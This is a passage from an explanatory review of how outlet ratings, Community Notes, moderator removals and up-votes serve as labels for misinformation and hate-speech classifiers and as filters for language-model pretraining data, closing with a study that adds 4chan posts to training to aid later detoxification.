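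They also shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that an outlet's label no longer reflected its reliability. On a random split, RoBERTa still predicted the shuffled labels with 95.0% accuracy, which it could only have done by recognising outlets, or groups of similar articles from them. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa relied on memorisation when the labels were real, but its drop in performance on unseen outlets suggests that it largely did.

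Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found a similar fall with other classifiers. One that relies on common words and phrases had an AUC of 0.97 on familiar outlets and 0.72 on new ones, even with the outlets' names deleted from the text. They suggest that classifiers can recognise outlets by their house style, such as the New York Times referring to the president as "Mr." For a classifier that uses only features of style and psychology, such as punctuation and emotional tone, AUC fell less on a second dataset, from 0.80 to 0.73. The fall was also fairly small for two classifiers that use information about who shared each article.

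Verhoeven and colleagues ran the broadest test, using six years of NELA data combined. After they corrected publishers' names, removed duplicates and masked text in which outlets mention themselves, they had 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They trained a model several times, each time withholding a different kind of article. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

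| Withheld from training | Score on familiar kinds | Score on the withheld kind |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
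| Other questionable publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The model could not have learned from its training articles which claims about a new virus were true, yet its score did not fall on articles about COVID-19. Familiar publishers probably wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else, so the model could still predict their ratings, which is all the test measures. The 0.46 therefore does not show that the model can detect false claims about COVID-19.

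The effect of time was also smaller than the average suggests. A model trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.45 on articles from 2022, almost the same as a model trained on 2022 articles. Every model trained on another year did poorly on articles from 2017, the smallest year in the dataset. Verma and Zhou and colleagues also found little or no drop in performance on later articles. Splitting a dataset by date is an easy test of a fake news detector if the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets.

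Performance fell less on new publishers in Verhoeven and colleagues' study than in Zhou and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues' accuracies would correspond to a fall in the Matthews coefficient from about 0.94 to 0.61 if their test was balanced and had equal error rates in both classes, because the coefficient is then twice the accuracy minus 1. Part of the difference is probably because Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of their model's weights frozen, which gave it less opportunity to memorise publishers. That model was poor at identifying an article's publisher, scoring only 0.18.

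Their greater variety of publishers also helped. When they kept only the most prolific publisher of each type in the training data, the average gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, although the number of articles barely changed. This supports training a model first on publisher labels from many outlets, then on articles that people have checked. It also suggests that models trained on corpora like ISOT, which takes all of its real articles from a single publisher, may do poorly on new publishers.

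A language model's prior knowledge of the news can also affect its score on publisher labels. On a sample of 28,000 articles, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52 without training on the dataset, compared with 0.41 for the trained model. Its written reasoning often referred to publishers and people quoted in the article, drawing on prior knowledge of their reliability. Current models are stronger and have more of this knowledge, so their scores on publisher labels may increasingly measure their knowledge of outlets' reputations.

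### When the classifier may be right and the label wrong

When articles are labelled by outlet, a classifier can be marked wrong for calling an accurate article from a fake news site credible. Bozarth and Budak found that four of the five classifiers they tested were more likely to call an article from a fake news site credible if it was about the election, for example about poll results. They point out that such sites may publish mostly accurate articles on that subject.

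All five classifiers also wrongly flagged articles from credible right-leaning outlets more often than articles from credible left-leaning ones. One explanation is that the training data contained few left-leaning fake news sites, so the models associated conservative language with unreliability. Another is that some credible conservative outlets did repeat false stories, so the classifiers were right to flag some articles that the outlets' ratings treated as reliable. This is hard to test without reading the articles, and it would not explain the false alarms on accurate stories. Four of the classifiers had the same problem with small credible sites, perhaps because those sites were unfamiliar.

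### What publisher ratings are good for

Publisher ratings are much easier to defend as descriptions of publishers. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that they were generally highly correlated. They then combined the ratings into scores for 11,520 news sites. Since the experts broadly agree on which outlets are better, a conclusion about low-quality outlets probably does not depend on one organisation's opinion.

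Researchers use the ratings to study which outlets people see or share. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used Lin and colleagues' scores to compare news links on seven social media platforms in January 2024. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* studied visits to unreliable sites through search engines. It used two separate definitions of an unreliable site, a NewsGuard score below 60 out of 100 and an MBFC factual reporting rating of low or very low, so that the results would not depend on one organisation's definition.

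The publisher's rating is the right kind of label for these questions because they are about contact with an outlet. Nobody could fact-check every link on seven platforms, and someone who regularly visits a site that invents stories is at some risk even if a particular article is accurate.

However, experts who agree on which outlets are better may still disagree on how many are bad. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) studied the 2016 US election using several published lists of fake and traditional news sites. The measured prevalence of fake news varied significantly with the list, but its changes over time and the ways its topics differed from those of traditional news were moderately consistent. These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, because two experts can rank ten equally popular outlets in the same order and still label different numbers of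 them as fake. If one labels the bottom two and the other the bottom four, the second will find twice as much fake news. Comparisons between groups or periods are therefore more reliable than totals.

Agreement among experts about an outlet does not make its label more accurate for single articles. Suppose six experts all rate an outlet as unreliable, and 30% of its stories are false. A story picked at random still has a 30% chance of being false. If a researcher counts 1,000 visits to random stories on the site, they can correctly report 1,000 visits to an unreliable source, but reporting 1,000 visits to false stories would overstate the number by about 700.

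Even comparisons between groups of readers can be wrong if the groups read different stories from the same outlet. If one group mostly reads its sports pages and another mostly reads its health advice, they could visit the outlet equally often but see very different amounts of false information.

### Community Notes as labels

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, avoids this problem because its users judge individual posts. A volunteer contributor writes a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other contributors rate whether the note is helpful. X shows the note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

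X's published scoring method estimates this agreement by predicting each rating from four terms:

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, and *i*ᵤ is how generously the rater tends to rate. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which is inferred from past ratings rather than stated politics. The term *i*ₙ is the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint does not explain. A note gets the status "helpful" only if its *i*ₙ is high enough.

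Suppose that 90 raters from one side and 10 from the other judge a note, and that all of the 90 but only one of the 10 find it helpful. A simple vote would give it 91% approval. If the raters are equally generous, the formula instead weighs the two viewpoints evenly, at 100% and 10%, and puts the shared appeal at 55%. A note that 80% of each side found helpful would do much better, despite having fewer supporters in total. (The real method also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings.)

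A note rated helpful by people with different viewpoints is a more convincing label than a vote total, because a large group cannot decide the rating just by outnumbering its opponents. But the raters are judging the note rather than the post, and a note can be helpful because it adds context to a true post. Raters with different viewpoints can also share a mistake, so their agreement is not proof.

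Posts that have no helpful note are harder to handle. They are unlabelled rather than confirmed as accurate, because nobody may have written a note, too few people may have rated it, or the raters may have disagreed.

Suppose that a researcher collects 10,000 posts, of which 500 are misleading. Notes on 100 of these will eventually earn helpful status, 40 of them within a day, and no accurate post gets one. The label depends on when the researcher looks:

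| | After one day | After all the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled misleading | 40 | 100 |
| Recall | 8% | 20% |
| Misleading posts labelled accurate | 460 | 400 |
| Apparent prevalence (true figure 5%) | 0.4% | 1% |

The posts without notes might be clean enough for training a classifier, since over 95% of them are accurate in both cases, but the labels would be useless for estimating how common misleading posts are. Waiting longer helps only with the late notes, because notes on which the two sides disagree may never reach helpful status.

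The missing notes are unlikely to be a random sample. Contributors from both sides may readily agree about a fake celebrity giveaway but disagree about a misleading claim on immigration. If they agree on notes for 40% of misleading giveaways and 5% of misleading immigration posts, the giveaways will be labelled as misleading at eight times the rate, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to overlook political falsehoods.

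## Whose speech do community labels get wrong?

If Community Notes miss more misleading posts about immigration than about giveaways, much of the harm falls on immigrants. Other labelling errors harm the people who wrote the text. For example, moderators may remove one group's harmless posts more often than another's. A dataset that treats removed posts as harmful then mislabels them, and a classifier trained on it may flag similar posts elsewhere. Most studies measure only one of these steps. Unequal removal is therefore a good reason to suspect a classifier trained on removals, but it doesn't show how often the classifier mislabels each group's posts.

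### Slurs that are not attacks

People use slurs to attack others, but they also quote slurs to object to them, and members of the targeted groups reclaim them as jokes or terms of affection. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, studied these differences in the Slur-Corpus, 39,811 Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019 that each contain a slur and that annotators had sorted by how the writer used it.

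| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| A different word with the same spelling | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% |

A word list would be wrong about almost half of the corpus, though the share may differ on Reddit as a whole because the corpus deliberately includes both hostile and supportive subreddits. One harmless comment, from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, praises a singer for nearly hitting a man who had used a slur against her security guard. In r/Honda, a slur for trans people is short for "transmission".

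Kurrek and colleagues trained BERT on the annotators' labels, with and without the name of the subreddit each comment came from. They also made *subreddit embeddings*, lists of numbers that place subreddits close together if they share many active users. In another version, they used these embeddings to add the names of the five most similar subreddits.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Derogatory uses caught | Reclaimed uses wrongly flagged |
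|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.3% | 70.8% | 53.2% |
| BERT, comment only | 88.6% | 88.1% | 47.2% |
| BERT, with subreddit name | 89.3% | 88.1% | 39.6% |
| BERT, with name and five similar subreddits | 89.2% | 87.8% | 39.8% |

The subreddit's name helped a little, and the embeddings added nothing further. The seemingly large drop in false alarms on reclaimed slurs amounts to about 42 comments. Across the whole corpus, adding the name corrected 1,364 errors and introduced 1,067 new ones, including 480 harmless comments that the model now labelled derogatory.

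Even the best version flagged about 40% of reclaimed slurs, compared with 9% of the other harmless uses in the second row of the first table. Bad labels are probably not the main reason, since annotators read every comment. Reclaimed slurs make up only one comment in 72, so a model can do well in training while getting many of them wrong.

### Community as context and as label

In this experiment, the model receives the subreddit's name as context, but its training labels come from annotators, so it can learn when the text matters more than the forum.

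Suppose that 10% of the comments containing a slur in a support community are derogatory, compared with 90% in a hateful forum. Those percentages are also the chance that a single such comment is derogatory if its wording gives no clue. But if the comment is a threat whose wording is 50 times as common in derogatory comments as in harmless ones, the chance rises to about 85% in the support community and almost 100% in the hateful forum. A source label would mark everything in the support community as harmless, including the threat.

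The forum is useful context partly because it suggests who is speaking. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators generally accepted a slur from someone outside the targeted group only if the writer clearly meant no insult, such as when objecting to someone else's use of it. When the writer belonged to the group, annotators were more likely to see harm if the slur was aimed at another person. All the models tested overwhelmingly flagged reclaimed slurs as harmful.

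Communities also disagree about reclaimed words, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation does not capture these differences. A forum's name would therefore be an unreliable guide to how each member feels about a slur.

The problem extends to slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two classifiers on examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's annotated comments flagged 7.8% of them, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. HateBERT's extra training on posts from banned subreddits might explain some of the gap, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two classifiers differ in other ways.

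### Unequal removal

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The table gives the shares who said yes. An odds ratio divides one group's odds of removal by another's, so 1 means no difference.

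| Group and comparison | Lost content | Odds ratio | Lost an account | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender (cisgender) | 46% (26%) | 3.22 | 19% (10%) | 4.01 |
| Conservative (moderate) | 34% (25%) | 1.77 | 21% (10%) | 2.94 |
| Black (white) | No clear difference | 1.43 | 16% (10%) | 2.51 |

The odds ratios adjust for age, education, income and the other identities, but not for what people posted or how often. People who post more give moderators more to remove. The researchers also recruited extra conservatives after noticing early signs that conservatives lost more content, which could exaggerate a difference that arose by chance.

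The reasons for removal matter more for labelling than the rates. Haimson and colleagues analysed a second survey of 207 people who were conservative, trans or Black and had lost content or accounts. Of the 70 conservatives, 20% described losing posts that the researchers judged clearly false, and 19% had lost posts about Covid-19. Of the 66 trans participants, 21% had lost material that a site treated as "adult" although it appeared to follow the site's rules. One had lost a Tumblr selfie in which tape covered their chest. Another 15% of trans participants had lost posts that insulted or criticised a dominant group, such as men or white people. Of the 100 Black participants, 11% had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

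If these descriptions are accurate, removal labels would often be right about the conservatives' posts and wrong about the trans participants' posts, even though both groups lost content unusually often. However, the researchers had only the participants' accounts of what was removed. They also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which may have affected how they classified disputed posts.

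The survey is only indirect evidence about datasets of Reddit comments. Of the participants who had lost content, 7.5% had lost it on Reddit, and some of the lost posts were pictures. Participants also attributed 68% of content removals to the platform itself, whereas most Reddit datasets record decisions by volunteer moderators and their bots.

### Political bias among moderators

In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018) did try to control for behaviour. They studied a debate group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters. The group's moderators cross out offending passages but usually leave them readable, so the researchers could analyse the original text of the moderated posts. The data cover 350,376 posts by 3,320 users over almost ten years.

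The researchers used other users' "agree" and "disagree" tags to identify who usually held minority views, which on this forum were mostly conservative. They used a language model to sort sentences by what they do in a conversation, such as making a claim or questioning someone else's view, and scored each post on the three kinds of sentence most associated with moderation. At the same score, the odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for a minority-view user as for a majority-view user.

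The control for behaviour is rough, since "thank you" and a sarcastic "le sigh" belong to the same category. Some of the remaining gap could therefore reflect rudeness. It could also come from user reports to the moderators, because people with unpopular opinions have more opponents who might report them.

Shen and colleagues call the effect negligible because its standardised size (Cohen's *d*) is only 0.13. That is reasonable for a forum user, since moderation is rare, but the effect could be large in a dataset of moderated posts. Suppose moderators act on 0.5% of majority users' posts and minority users write a quarter of all posts. If the odds of moderation are 5.7 times as high for minority users' posts, moderators act on about 2.8% of them. Minority users would then write 65% of the moderated posts but only about 25% of the others, so a classifier could easily learn to treat conservative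 vocabulary as a sign of harm.

The same moderators allowed swearing, and users often quoted slurs while debating language. Removal labels from this forum might therefore be more accurate than a word list for posts that quote slurs, despite the possible political bias.

According to their abstract, reposted in *New Analysis* (2024), Huang, Choi and Wan used removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users and estimated people's politics from their language and networks. They found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that conflicted with their own politics. After a removal, users also wrote less about politics in the same subreddit, so a dataset would lose some of their acceptable comments too.

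The abstract gives no effect size. It also mentions no control for rudeness, a serious gap because people may be ruder in subreddits where they disagree with the regulars. Huang told Godfrey in an interview for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (2024) that the bias is not limited to one side. But the biases may not cancel out in a pooled dataset, because fewer than 19% of Reddit's users lean right, according to *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* (2021).

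Experiments give stronger evidence that disagreement itself can affect removals. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, supporters of causes such as gun rights or abortion rights moderated what they believed were real forums. They removed more opposing comments than supportive ones, even when the opposing comments were polite. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* reports that people whose identity was closely tied to the cause removed almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of agreeable ones. Less committed people removed about 20% of both. The participants were not necessarily moderators, so these rates may not apply to real forums. However, volunteers who run political forums may well resemble the more committed group.

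Haimson and colleagues cite research on YouTube that attributed heavier moderation of comments on right-leaning videos to misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. A gap in removals can therefore have an explanation other than the moderators' politics.

### How a forum becomes known as hateful

Researchers who label text by its source often choose hateful forums from lists of banned forums or from press reports, so they may overlook equally hateful forums that attracted less attention.

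Habib and Nithyanand (2022), in *Exploring the Magnitude and Effects of Media Influence on Reddit Moderation*, identified 120 subreddits that Reddit banned or restricted for hate or harassment between 2015 and early 2020. They matched each one with an unsanctioned subreddit that had a similar share of posts and comments rated toxic by Perspective, which averaged 24% in both groups. Major American news outlets had mentioned the sanctioned subreddits negatively 463 times before Reddit acted, compared with 31 times for the matched subreddits.

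Only 43 of the 120 subreddits had press coverage beforehand, so it can't explain every sanction. Complaints from other Reddit users also predicted sanctions. Once the researchers accounted for press coverage and complaints, toxicity had no clear effect of its own. This doesn't prove that publicity caused the bans, because journalists and Reddit's staff might both have reacted to something that Perspective doesn't measure, such as organised harassment.

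Perspective may also have overstated the toxicity of some of the matched forums. Kurrek and colleagues report that comments in a parody subreddit for trans people had a median toxicity score as high as 90%. If some matched forums were like this one, Reddit was right to leave them alone.

Other matches look more alike. Perspective rated 45% of the text in r/TheRedPill as toxic and 46% in r/asktrp, a related subreddit that Reddit had not sanctioned. In Kurrek and colleagues' embeddings, both were among the closest neighbours of r/MGTOW, another misogynistic subreddit. A researcher using a list of sanctions would label r/TheRedPill's comments as harmful and might include r/asktrp's in the harmless comparison data.

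The lists are also skewed towards English-language and American forums. Habib and Nithyanand counted only American news coverage, and *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* reports that about half of Reddit's users are in the United States. A forum whose members express contempt politely, or in a language few American journalists read, is less likely to attract attention, so its posts could enter a dataset as examples of safe text. How often this happens is unknown, because finding out would mean reading forums that nobody has a particular reason to suspect.

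Removal datasets favour large forums because training a classifier takes many examples from each forum. The widely used Reddit dataset began with removals from 41,097 subreddits, but *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* kept only the 100 with the most removals. The largest contributor was r/The_Donald, with 184,168 removed comments, or 6.5% of the total. Labels based on its moderators' decisions would be wrong for the hateful comments they left up, which would count as harmless, and for any polite criticism of Trump they removed, which would count as harmful.

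### The same words in a different year

A forum's reputation can change while its old posts stay the same. Reddit banned r/The_Donald in 2020. A researcher using a 2019 list of bans might treat a 2018 comment from the forum as ordinary political talk, while one using a 2021 list would label it hateful. Habib and Nithyanand describe an older case, r/jailbait, where people posted suggestive pictures of minors. Users voted it the best subreddit of 2008, and Reddit banned it in October 2011, the month after CNN criticised it.

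Removal labels change when platforms change their policies. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, note that X relaxed its moderation in 2022 and that Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with community moderation in 2025. On X, a post that moderators would have removed in 2021 might have stayed up in 2023. A dataset covering both years could then give almost identical posts opposite labels, and a classifier given only the text would have no way to account for the difference.

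Slang also spreads beyond the forum where it began. Habib and Nithyanand tracked words characteristic of sanctioned subreddits, such as r/Incels' derogatory terms for women. By their measure, use of r/Incels' vocabulary on the rest of Reddit grew by about 200% after the sanction, while use of r/uncensorednews's vocabulary fell by 2%. As a forum's words spread, they become weaker evidence that a comment came from there. People elsewhere may still use them hatefully, or may use them to mock the original users.

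None of these studies measures how much accuracy a classifier loses as its labels age. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) argue that automated moderation restricts future speech according to what people found acceptable in the past. The risk is greater when researchers keep reusing old data, as they have with the Reddit removals from 2016 and 2017.

### Are annotators any fairer?

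Annotated datasets have similar problems. Kurrek and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which harmless tweets in African American English, such as "I saw his ass yesterday", scored above 90% for toxicity. They also cite an analysis of annotated Wikipedia comments in which 58% of those containing the word "gay" were labelled toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. The annotators may have judged each comment correctly, but a classifier could still learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, much as one trained on a hateful forum can learn the forum's topic.

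The annotators' identity can also affect the labels. Binns and colleagues used Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten workers, to train ten classifiers on men's ratings and ten on women's. Both groups of classifiers caught 46% to 47% of the comments that men rated toxic, but only 42% to 43% of those that women rated toxic.

The paper's figures show that the classifiers passed similar shares of the comments that men and women found harmless, but missed more of the comments that women found toxic. This doesn't match the paper's description of the problem as a tendency to flag comments that women found acceptable. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which may have made their ratings harder to predict.

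A newer study by Chen and Lee covers more groups, using judgments by 16,221 American crowd workers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It compared ratings of the same comments, so differences in what each group read cannot explain the results. The predicted chance of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian raters and 35% for Black raters, both higher than for white raters. Women wanted more removals even though they did not see the comments as more toxic, so the gender gap can depend on whether raters are asked about toxicity or removal.

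Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these raters. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They measured how much these removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. With a team that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched Reddit moderators' gender, age and education, the reduction was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

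A representative team did not protect everyone equally. Black people had the smallest reductions of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, in all four realistic teams tested. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people fared as well as others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team, or roughly 70% if each removal needed a majority of five.

The raters gave their own opinions rather than applying a subreddit's rules, so these figures don't estimate what happens on Reddit. The measure also doesn't penalize removing harmless comments, so a team that deleted everything would score 100%. This means the measure can show who is left exposed to toxic comments, but not whose harmless speech the team would remove.

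Annotation still has one clear advantage in that researchers can look for bias directly. Several people can rate the same comment, and the dataset can record who they are. Binns and colleagues could compare men's and women's ratings because about 84% of the workers gave their gender as male or female. The moderators on Ravelry do not sign their decisions, and the main Reddit removal dataset does not even show whether a person or a bot acted.

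Moderators may understand their own community better than an outside annotator does. Someone who runs a support forum for trans people is likely to recognise a reclaimed slur as a joke and leave it up. The moderators of a hateful forum also understand its jokes, and may leave them up because they enjoy them.

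## What happens when community labels choose a language model's training data?

Developers of language models use community labels mainly to choose training text rather than to label it. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Nobody can read that much, so developers often rely on a site's reputation or readers' votes to decide what to include. Mistakenly excluding a harmless page matters little when there are billions of others, unless the excluded pages come mostly from one group of writers.

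### Banned forums and blocked websites

*Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens whose Reddit portion was selected using all three kinds of community label. Its makers started with 378 million posts written between 2005 and 2023 and excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits, everything that moderators had removed, and every comment with a score below 3. They compiled the list of subreddits by merging several lists of banned ones and adding any subreddit where more than 10% of posts were tagged as adult content. A subreddit could therefore be listed for hatred or for pornography.

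The two stated reasons for the cut-off at 3 are that low-scoring comments are more likely to be deep inside a thread and more likely to lead to emotional arguments. Neither reason is a judgment of harm. The rule also removes comments that nobody voted on, which probably far outnumber the disliked ones, judging by Glenski and Weninger's sample. Losing them is acceptable for a collection that needs only part of Reddit.

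Using votes to choose training data goes back at least to WebText, the dataset for OpenAI's GPT-2, which was built from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined WebText and OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. About 212,000 of OpenWebText's roughly 8 million documents, or nearly 3%, had been linked from subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted without closing). GPT-2's data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald. A minimum score can't keep out pages shared on a hateful forum, because the forum's own members can supply the votes.

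A page shared in a hateful forum may be an ordinary news report that angered the forum's members, so these figures don't mean that 3% of OpenWebText is hateful. Perspective rated 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText as toxic, although OpenAI had blocked some offensive subreddits from WebText. The two collections cover different periods and share less than a third of their documents, so the comparison can't show whether the blocking worked.

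Developers filter general web pages using lists of blocked domains, and several recent projects use the UT1 lists from a university in Toulouse. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing pages that were tagged as toxic because their addresses were on these lists. But the lists cover much more than toxicity. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German-language model for phones, mentions categories for adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news.

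The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) rejects a page before analysing its text if the page's domain is in any UT1 category. This step removed only 0.26% of the text, so its mistakes probably had little effect overall. They could still matter for a subject if much of the writing about it comes from a few blocked sites.

These examples come from open projects, which may not be typical of the most capable models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. The reports for ten of the models it lists, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention such filtering.

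### Up-votes as a definition of quality

Votes on a few texts can also affect which of billions of other texts a model is trained on. Developers train a classifier to recognise text similar to a set of good examples, then keep the web pages it scores highest. For GPT-3, the good examples included pages linked from up-voted Reddit posts.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* to find out whose writing it rated highest. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish random web text from an equal mix of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

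Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each difference was modest, but they add up. By the paper's estimates, a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and nearby homes cost four times as much, would average about 11 points out of 100 more than a school in an entirely rural county where 20% of local adults have degrees. These and the other measured features explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Among opinion pieces, the subject made a larger difference. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

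OpenWebText supplied only a third of the good examples, so votes can't be the whole explanation. The filter's quality scores also didn't differ between news outlets with high and low ratings for factual reporting. Those ratings describe outlets rather than articles, but a filter that measured reliability should still have scored the higher-rated outlets better.

The newer DataComp-LM filter uses votes more directly. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its good examples are synthetic instructions and answers, plus the top-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages.

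*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a version of this filter whose good examples also include chatbot conversations. Its developers divide the web pages on each topic into 20 tiers by score. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. Votes on a Reddit explanation can therefore help determine how often a model is trained on an unrelated web page, if at all.

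Nobody has labelled the random web pages as bad, so this is the positive-unlabelled problem described earlier. A good page may score poorly only because it doesn't look like an answer to a question. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the texts that one such filter scored lowest and suggests that the filter had learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality. The GPT-3 filter gave news articles higher scores than school newspapers. A news article could therefore pass one filter and fail the other, depending on which communities supplied the good examples.

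Stranisci and Hardmeier later extended the work of Gururangan and colleagues to other groups by applying seven filters to web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A quality filter based on WebText removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Among all mentions, including those of people of post-colonial origin, this filter would raise women's share from 21% to about 25%. A list of forbidden words instead removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%).

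*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections and found that texts written in African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Most of the automated filters for language, toxicity and quality were more likely to keep texts in White Mainstream English than texts in African American Language. Filtering by votes may add to this imbalance, but it is only one of several possible causes.

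Developers can also judge a choice of forums by its effect on the model. *Olmo 3* chose subreddits on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and replies as multiple-choice questions. A trial replaced half of 10 billion tokens of web text with these questions. The model's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, rose from 55.6 to 58.8, while its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 22.4 to 21.2. The trial measured what the model had learned, so it did not require every Reddit reply to be correct.

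### Adding 4chan on purpose

Most developers try to keep hateful forums out of training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including one could make a model easier to detoxify later.

Li and colleagues reason that a concept such as toxicity may correspond to a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They measure a concept's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. This ranges from 0, when the concept is separate from all the others, to 1, when it is indistinguishable from at least one. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. If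 toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it may therefore damage other concepts too.

For the main experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan's /pol/ in amounts from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice. The total training data ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

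They then steered the models with *inference-time intervention*. This method works on attention heads, the components of a model that combine information from different parts of a text. It uses simple classifiers to find the directions in these heads that separate toxic from harmless text. While the model writes, the method shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity. A larger shift suppresses toxicity more but can disrupt the model's other abilities.

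The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10% 4chan. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. The first set of prompts comes from ToxiGen, which covers 13 demographic groups, and the web prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Detoxification | ToxiGen | Web prompts | Loss |
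|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| C4 only | Fine-tuning on preferences (DPO) | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
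| Texts marked with toxicity scores (MEDA) | Prompt asking for a score of 0 | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Texts marked as toxic or not (INST) | Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
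| With 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before detoxification, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but at every strength of steering it was less toxic. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. With larger shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

However, strong steering made the model much worse at predicting text. A loss of 3.23 is equivalent to choosing each token from about 25 equally likely options, compared with 14 before steering. A fairer comparison is between versions with similar losses, where the benefit of 4chan data is much clearer on ToxiGen than on the web prompts. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. It produced much less toxicity on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more on the web prompts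 (14.28 against 13.33).

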